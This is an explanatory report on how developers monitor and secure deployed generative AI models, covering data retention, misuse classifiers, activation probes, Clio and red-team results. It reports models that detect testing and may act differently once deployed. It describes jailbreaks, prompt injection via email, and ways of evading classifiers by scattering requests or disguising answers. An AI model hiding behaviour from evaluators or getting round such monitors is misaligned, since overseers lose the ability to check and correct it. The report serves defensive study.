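# Limits on monitoring and securing deployed generative AI models

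## How generative AI is deployed and guarded

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. A developer is a company that trains a model and offers it to others; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A deployer is a business or agency that builds a product or service on a developer's model, such as a bank with an automated help desk. Developers say that they monitor how people use their models, block harmful uses and defend against attacks. How much of this they can do depends largely on what happens when a request reaches the model and on whose computers the model runs.

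### What a model does with a prompt

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers set these weights in two main stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. In post-training, they refine the model, often by having people rate its answers and then rewarding it for the kind they prefer. Post-training largely determines how a chatbot responds to users, including its refusal of some requests.

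The text that a user sends is the prompt. A language model works on it in small units, or tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score for how well that token would come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is usually

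p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first has a 73% chance; at 0.5 it has 88%. So the same prompt can lead to different answers, because an early draw that goes the other way changes everything after it. An operator can push the temperature close to zero and get nearly the same text each time, though rounding differences on busy servers can still tip a close call. Most image generators work by another method, but they too start from random numbers.

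This matters for safety because a refusal, like any other output, has a probability. If a model refuses some request 999 times in 1,000, a person who sends it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the responses are independent.

Users seldom see everything that the model receives. The developer or deployer usually places a system prompt before the user's words, with instructions about the product's role, tone and limits. A bank might use one to tell the model to discuss only the bank's own accounts. The model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and any web pages or files the product has fetched as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part came from, and post-training makes the model more likely to follow the system prompt when the parts conflict, though nothing in the model's computation guarantees that it will.

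A finished product also contains more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and connections to other applications. Some systems are agents, which give the model tools such as a browser and let it work through a task with little human oversight. Many of the protections described below are part of the system, not the weights, so anyone who takes only the weights can run the model without them.

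### Four routes to the user

| Route | Who runs the model | Who deals with the user |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | The developer |
| The developer's programming interface (API) | The developer | The deployer |
| A cloud provider's platform | Usually the cloud provider, by agreement with the developer | The deployer, as the cloud provider's customer |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever downloads them | Whoever downloads them |

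The app is the simple case because one company holds the account, the conversation and the model. With an API, one company's software sends requests to another's. A shop's customer service chatbot, for example, may look like the shop's own work even though every question goes to the developer's servers for an answer. The developer has an account for the shop but often doesn't know who is typing.

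Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also rent out models on their cloud platforms, alongside storage and computing power. A hospital that already keeps its records with one of them may prefer to get its AI there too. Its contract, account and bills are then with the cloud provider, a third company between the patient and the developer.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware without the developer's involvement. If a hosting company runs the model and sells access, that company decides what to filter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace because the developer cannot recall them, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run them where nobody is monitoring. In the other deployment routes, cloud providers, developers and hosting platforms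 share little information with one another, which makes it hard to tell which risks are the most likely or the most serious.

### One request, several checks

Suppose someone signs in to a developer's app and asks for help with software that would lock up a hospital's files for ransom. This is misuse because the developer's policies forbid it. Any measure meant to stop the model from helping is a safeguard, and the app usually has several.

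The oldest safeguard is the trained refusal, which developers build into the model's weights before deployment. They strengthen it through adversarial training, in which they construct attacks that make the model misbehave and then train it to handle those attacks properly. But developers need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers who find a new trick have an advantage until the next update.

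The system may also check the prompt with a classifier, a program that sorts text into classes (here, allowed and suspect). The classifier scores the prompt, and if the score is above some threshold, the system blocks the prompt or flags it for later review. Because the classifier is separate from the model, a trick that defeats the model's trained refusal will not necessarily defeat the classifier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

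An innocent-looking prompt can produce a harmful reply, so a second classifier may check the output and cut it off. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the operator can check that too. But a developer who trains a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning may end up with misleading reasoning.

All of these checks look at a single exchange, or a short stretch of one. A patient user can break the ransom job into small, ordinary programming questions and spread them over several conversations. Account-level review addresses this by having automated tools or staff look at what one account has asked for over time. If the pattern is bad enough, the company bans the account. One developer told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, that it collects information on users who break its policies and restricts their further use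 of the model. Enforcement sometimes gets in the way of researchers who probe models for weaknesses, because they can look much like attackers. A banned user can also try to open another account or turn to an open-weight model.

Engineers call this stacking of imperfect measures defence-in-depth. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares it to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice has solid cheese behind it. The benefit depends on whether the measures miss the same requests. In a hypothetical case where three checks each miss one harmful request in ten, only one in 1,000 gets through all three if their misses are independent, but one in ten still gets through if they all miss the same requests. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, since a disguise that fools one classifier has a fair chance of fooling another trained on similar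 examples.

The full set of safeguards exists only when one company runs both the model and the product built on it. When another company deploys the model through an API, the developer can close that company's account, but it is up to the deployer to ban an individual customer for misuse. When someone downloads the model's weights, the only safeguard included is the model's training to refuse certain requests, which that person can remove with further training.

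### Misuse by a user and attacks on a user

If the model refuses to help the would-be extortionist extort the hospital, he may try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests that its developer trained or configured it to refuse.

Other attacks harm the user. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. For example, an office worker might ask an AI agent to summarise her inbox, where one email contains instructions written for the model. The agent can't reliably tell her instructions from the attacker's, so it sends the attacker a confidential file. The checks from the ransom example work poorly here. Her request was innocent, sending a file is an ordinary task that may not trigger a trained refusal, and banning the account would punish the victim.

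Data poisoning means planting or altering training data to change how a model behaves. The attacker may finish months before anyone prompts the model, and there may be no account to review.

"Prompt injection" and "jailbreak" have no settled definitions. In its October 2024 report on how companies train and deploy generative AI, GAO used "prompt injection" broadly, for any input text that changes a model's behaviour, and treated a jailbreak as a prompt injection that aims to get around the safeguards. A count of prompt injections in GAO's sense would therefore include many cases in which the user is the attacker.

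### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test their models before release, partly by red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why even thorough testing before release cannot be enough. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It covers post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring how a model behaves and how people use it once it is in service, and divides this monitoring into six categories, ranging from whether the system still works to its large-scale effects on people.

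Testers work in controlled settings with prompts they thought of, but the public will enter many others. Outputs also vary randomly, so one good answer to a prompt does not guarantee another. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 independent trials can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, and only for prompts like those tested. By October 2024, one developer had publicly reported more than 200 million weekly users for a single model, according to GAO. If each of 200 million users made one request a week, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would result in 200,000 failures a week.

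Some models can detect when they are being tested. Rao and colleagues cite cases of this, which raise the suspicion that such models behave differently once deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Adding more test prompts does not help much if the model can recognise them.

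The system people use is rarely exactly the one the developer tested. Deployers add their own system prompts, documents and tools, and developers keep adjusting a model after release with further training and new connections to outside data. Each change can introduce a weakness that was not there during testing.

Developers still need to test models before release, and Rao and colleagues treat monitoring as a complement to that testing. Monitoring detects a failure only after someone has run into it. For an open-weight model, testing before release is also the developer's last chance to withhold the weights.

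### The government bodies

GAO, the auditor, works largely from company documents and interviews. In its 2024 report, it described the practices developers said they followed but did not evaluate how well those practices worked.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become CAISI, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. By 12 October, the centre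 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Rao and colleagues published their monitoring study under the CAISI name.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently become an informal boss to the centre's staff. But later that month the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra help that people get from AI. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests advanced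 models for the UK government and has roughly eight times the budget.

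## What developers can see of how their models are used

A company that runs a model processes every prompt as plain text, so it can run a classifier on each request regardless of the customer's contract. Spotting a pattern over several weeks is harder because it requires stored conversations and a person or program with permission to review them. Developers' promises about storing and reviewing conversations depend on the customer, the model and whose computers it runs on, and several changed in 2026.

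### The developer's own app and API

Developers can see the most about how their models are used when people use the developers' own apps. They know which account is being used, and they have to store conversations so that users can return to them. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs on all its free and paid consumer plans, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of businesses' API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may include prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier results. A business can apply for terms that keep its content out of these logs. The best known is zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep the customer's prompts and responses. In return, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies.

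Zero data retention has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it, even when the customer has zero data retention. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them. Some features also need storage to work. For example, Anthropic holds batch jobs for 29 days and does not stop zero-retention customers from submitting them, so an engineer can take data outside the arrangement just by using batch processing. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, customers who connect a model to Google Search must let Google store the resulting queries for up to three days. For Google Maps, the period is 30 days.

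On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring anyone using its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. This included businesses that had zero data retention for older models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to each successor, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for instance, an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic has since made exceptions for some business customers.

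### When a cloud provider runs the model

When a model is offered on another company's cloud platform, its developer may receive no data about how it is used. Microsoft promises customers of its Foundry platform that their prompts to OpenAI's models are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft looks for abuse itself. If its software finds signs of abuse, Microsoft may have AI models review a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs, followed by Microsoft employees if necessary. Some customers can get Microsoft to turn off storage and human review, though Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without them.

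Foundry also offers Claude, with Anthropic as the data processor, meaning the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. A hospital could therefore use two models through one Microsoft account and have a different company responsible for each model's records.

In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock, Amazon's AI platform, had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. With earlier Claude models, everything had stayed inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the content, carries out the human review that Anthropic requires, and does not share the content with Anthropic.

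The table gives the standard terms in late 2026. The Microsoft figure is older and comes from a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025). The Bedrock rows come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and the Google rows come from Google Cloud.

| Where the model runs | Model | Content kept to detect abuse | Whose staff may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
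| OpenAI's API | OpenAI models | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's API | Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and outputs, 30 days | Anthropic's, mainly if flagged |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Fable | All prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | AWS's, if flagged |
| Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI models, except open-weight ones | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Nobody's: the review is automated |
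| Google Cloud | Most Google models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google's |
| Google Cloud | Claude Fable and Mythos; GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Google's, if flagged |
| Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI models | Samples of suspicious traffic, up to 30 days | Microsoft's |

Even these terms depend on the contract. Google's 90-day rule covers only customers who signed up under its online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, typically larger organisations, are exempt by default.

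The companies' documents also conflict about where customer data goes. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share their Fable 5 prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic says that data retained on Google's platform stays there. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, one that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages, which may explain some of the discrepancy. A customer who reads only one company's page could easily misunderstand who holds its data.

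### Deployers, agents and downloaded weights

Suppose a company builds a homework helper on a developer's API and sells it to 50,000 pupils. All their questions reach the developer under one account, so if one pupil splits a malware project across several requests, those requests are mixed in with everyone else's. Unless the company passes on something that identifies each user, the developer has little to show that the requests are connected. Under zero data retention, the developer also has no earlier questions to compare with new ones.

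A deployer that serves schools can tell its pupils apart, but it may have no classifier for malware and no staff to investigate alerts, and it may have promised the schools that it keeps no records. OpenAI makes zero-retention customers responsible for their own users. These customers can see more about their users than OpenAI can, but they often have less experience with misuse. The developer may also misread what it does see. For example, a security firm's product might send questions about malware all day for good reasons that the prompts may not explain.

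Agents spread the records of a model's use across still more systems. An agent fixing a billing fault for a company might read a complaint in one firm's help desk software, search the web, run commands on an employee's laptop and update a database that another firm hosts. The developer receives the text that goes into and out of the model, including whatever the tools send back, but doesn't necessarily learn what a command did to the laptop afterwards. When Claude operates a computer, the screenshots and files stay in the customer's environment. Once OpenAI's or Anthropic's models send data to an outside tool, the tool's owner decides how long to keep it.

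If an agent deletes the wrong invoices, an investigator may need logs from four or five places, and some of them may already be gone. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as a monitoring challenge. Some business customers can at least get a long record of agent sessions run on their employees' machines. Anthropic's service for compliance departments stores transcripts of these sessions for six years by default, except where zero data retention applies.

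When someone runs a model from downloaded weights, the developer has no logs of its use, no account to ban and no way to patch the copy. If the developer discovers a weakness, it can publish a corrected version, but a person who wants to exploit the weakness has good reason to keep the old one. The developer has to learn about misuse from others, such as victims, researchers or the police.

A hosting company could monitor an open-weight model much as OpenAI monitors its API, but hosts often choose not to. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for the open models on its platform. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the retention rule that applies to OpenAI's other models on Bedrock.

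Legitimate users may choose an open-weight model mainly because its developer cannot see how they use it. A hospital that runs such a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to anyone, and it can log its staff's use in as much detail as it wants.

### Privacy law, contracts and the New York Times order

Conversations with chatbots contain a lot of personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to them. Its data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Its storage limitation principle allows an organisation to keep data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires.

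The regulation does not forbid monitoring for safety or specify how many days logs may be kept, but a company must be able to justify what it keeps. Keeping logs for thirty days to detect hacking attempts is easier to justify than keeping them indefinitely in case they prove useful. However, nobody knows in advance which conversations will matter. A harmless question about network settings may become necessary evidence only when a second question arrives three weeks later.

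Business customers have legal duties of their own. A bank that sends client data to an AI company remains responsible for it, so the bank's lawyers have to approve the AI company's retention policy. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* described retention by the provider as "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses said of its 30-day rule that adding another company that holds their data meant notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules would not normally allow access for an AI company's reviewers.

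A court can stop a company from deleting data. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and on 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to find out whether the chats that users deleted contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. The order covered temporary chats and the API outputs of paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* reported that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the order an "overreach".

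OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the news organisations. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The New York Times also demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI fought this, lost its appeal and complied, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. A judge had suspended the deletion policy that people uninvolved in the case had relied on when they deleted their chats.

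### The argument over keeping more

The argument for retaining exchanges is that some misuse, like the ransom job split into small questions, can't be detected from any single exchange. A system that discards each exchange can't connect the hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request that someone might send in the hope that one will get through. Anthropic also cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which can involve many small tasks across several accounts, and criminals who steal a business's login details. Requests made with stolen details may be unremarkable in themselves, and detecting that they differ from the business's usual activity requires a record of that activity.

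In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that its existing checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction individually and so could miss harmful intentions. It also described a risk that involves no bad intentions on the user's part, which is that an agent keeps working after the user has told it to stop.

These arguments are plausible and come from companies with access to the evidence, but neither announcement gives a figure for how much misuse a month of logs reveals beyond what instant checks catch. So it is hard to tell whether 30 days is the right period or a week would work nearly as well.

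One privacy argument against retaining conversations is that a company cannot leak data it never stored, or be ordered by a court to hand it over. A stored conversation might contain a diagnosis, details of an unannounced merger or a client's confession to a lawyer. Access logs and approved reviewers reduce the chance that an employee will abuse this data, but they do not protect it from a court order. Classifiers also make mistakes, so some of the conversations kept longest because they look suspicious will belong to doctors, novelists and security researchers doing their jobs. A determined criminal who wants to avoid retention can switch to an open-weight model, though perhaps a weaker one.

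Anthropic wrote in its risk report that it expected the 30-day rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Less than three months after imposing the rule, the company gave way to pressure from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The rule remains the default, but eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention for a limited time, which on Bedrock lasts until 31 December 2026.

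OpenAI and Anthropic now propose to look for patterns without their staff reading the conversations. In the zero-retention version of OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, the customer stores the conversations on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's software analyses related interactions together and sends OpenAI an alert that gives the type and severity of the activity but no text. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets a customer keep the records in its own cloud account, where automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The alerts go to the customer's own staff.

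Letting customers choose whether to share what they wrote with the developer works well for a bank worried about a stolen password, since the bank wants to catch the thief as much as the developer does. It works less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. OpenAI may have to decide whether to suspend a business that hasn't shared what it wrote. Attackers who use accounts at several companies are also hard to investigate, since each company holds only part of the evidence.

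OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing. In one version of this change, it stores their content in encrypted logs that staff may not read unless the law requires it. In another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read whatever OpenAI's classifiers flag.

### Studying conversations without reading them

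Developers also want to know what ordinary people use their models for, but reading millions of chats would be impractical and intrusive. A user who asks Claude to help her write to her landlord about damp in her flat, for example, might give her name and address. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system, in which AI models read the conversations and human analysts see only summaries of large groups of them.

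1. A model summarises the conversation, with instructions to leave out anything private. The result might be "asks for help writing a complaint to a landlord".
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings end up close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into clusters. It starts with a set of central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group and repeats until the groups settle.
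3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again leaving out private details.
5. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio then groups the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst might start at "writing assistance" and work down to letters to landlords. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

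To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in several languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. That is a good result, though real conversations wander more than artificial ones. To test privacy, they ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because there were far fewer clusters to check than conversations. If each cluster had to contain at least 50 conversations, for example, there could be at most 100 clusters, and finding no leaks in 100 clusters is compatible with a leak in up to about 3% of clusters.

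The protections can also fail under attack. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats in a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted, as reported in *CLIOPATRA*. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described mitigations it was exploring. Anthropic has also had outside testers try to identify users, and they failed, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit did not consider an attacker with the capabilities used in their study.

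Clio's privacy protections limit what it can reveal. Discarding small clusters protects individuals' privacy, but it would also hide a handful of people working on something dangerous. So when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts this way, which were producing keywords for search engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they amounted to coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts. It does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone, because some innocent users will always be grouped into suspicious clusters.

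Even without those protections, Clio finds only patterns shared by many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. The safety searches cover Anthropic's app and part of the traffic on its own API, but exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

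## How automated misuse detection works and where it fails

Clio finds patterns across many conversations, usually after they have ended. To stop a single dangerous answer before the user reads it, a developer needs fast, cheap classifiers that check every message as it arrives. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking everything with a second model as capable as the one answering could double the cost of the service. Developers therefore run a cheap check on all traffic and use stronger models only on what it flags.

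### The detection pipeline

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes one such arrangement. A fast classifier checks whether a message relates to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the message goes to a second model that OpenAI trained to reason about its rules. This model identifies the kind of risk the response poses and blocks it if the risk is high. An account that crosses certain risk thresholds may get a closer automated review and, in some cases, a human one.

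Many classifiers are language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its own. Staff write a list of rules, called a constitution, that sorts topics into allowed and forbidden. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes both allowed and forbidden questions and answers, and software translates and rephrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks. Anthropic uses these examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier predicts after every token whether the full response will be harmful, so it can stop the response mid-sentence.

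Instead of reading text, a probe works on the model's internal activity. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Developers run labelled examples through the model and adjust w and b until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. The model already computes the activations, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters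 would need about 8 billion.

Training a probe is difficult because the labels usually describe a whole exchange, while the probe must give a score at every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same innocent question about laboratory equipment, but only one might go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues give the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so it can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not stop a response.

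OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while it runs a separate check to determine whether to continue. A probe must be trained separately for each model, and training one requires access to the model's activations. A deployer that uses the model through an ordinary API can therefore monitor only text.

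Lowering a classifier's threshold raises its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. It also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags.

### Why most flags are false

A detector can be right about almost every message and still be wrong about almost every message it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. If p is the share of all messages that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

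precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a service handles a billion messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall catches 950 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about a million harmless messages, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. At five minutes per flag, human review would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about forty people.

A second classifier could check everything that the first one flags. If it has 90% recall, a 1% false positive rate, and errors independent of the first one's, it keeps 855 of the 950 harmful messages and about 10,000 of the million harmless ones. Precision rises to about 8%, and the reviewers need about 900 hours, but the two stages together miss 145 harmful messages instead of the 50 that the first misses alone.

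Better recall would barely change the precision. Even if the first classifier caught all 1,000 harmful messages, it would raise about a million false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, which is hard even to measure. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, ran one text classifier on 3,217 harmless coding sessions with no false flags. They calculated that the classifier's true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%.

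The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, because the harmless messages that the first stage flags are those that look dangerous, such as a toxicology student's homework, and the second stage is more likely to misclassify them too. If it wrongly kept 10% of these flags instead of 1%, about 100,000 false flags would remain and precision would drop below 1%. Combining different kinds of detector helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks.

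Precision also depends on how common the misuse is. If the harmful messages were a hundred times as common, the first classifier alone would have a precision of nearly 9%. The same detector can therefore be useful for catching routine fraud but nearly useless, without a second stage, for catching someone planning a biological weapon. A company can also block an answer on much weaker evidence than it would need to ban a customer or call the police, because a user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question.

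### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

If a classifier flags 95% of messages that make forbidden requests, someone who openly makes fifty such requests will almost certainly set it off. But an attacker who finds one disguise that the classifier doesn't recognise may be able to use it all fifty times. Anthropic's testers therefore looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request on one system.

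Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude guarded by their classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to be a success, but the researchers then found a software fault that had let the system keep sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the response.

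The classifiers in that contest were impractical for everyday use because they refused too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers needed 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3.8 million extra refusals per billion messages. The best evidence from human attackers therefore comes from the earlier version, not the one with the tolerable refusal rate.

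Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the parts of a forbidden request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier checking only the answer would miss it. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the response together with the prompt. This worked better but took more computing power, so they put lighter checks in front of it. The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

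| Design | Computing cost relative to the oldest design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

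Anthropic calls the last design production-grade. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier, and the system averaged their two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. This design adds less than 1% to computing if the oldest design adds about as much as Sharma and colleagues measured.

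The saving is well established, but the gain in security is less certain because it is estimated from a single vulnerability found in about 1,700 hours of attacks. Even if the newest design were no better than the oldest, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs. However, expert attackers outside the programme found some for the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

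At a refusal rate of 0.05%, users would see only one refusal in 2,000 requests, but there would be 500,000 refusals per billion requests. If only 1,000 of those billion requests were harmful, at least 99.8% of the refusals would be mistakes. Blocking would still be worthwhile if one harmful answer did more damage than about 500 wrongful refusals, which is more plausible for nerve agents than for minor fraud.

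### Results from other developers

The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless messages the testers choose. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyberattack requests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models that read the prompts. Their preferred probe finds the stretch of text with the highest score, so a long document cannot dilute a short harmful passage.

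| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long harmless prompts | Wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | Wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
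| Attacks that develop over several messages | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New disguises written by an AI | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

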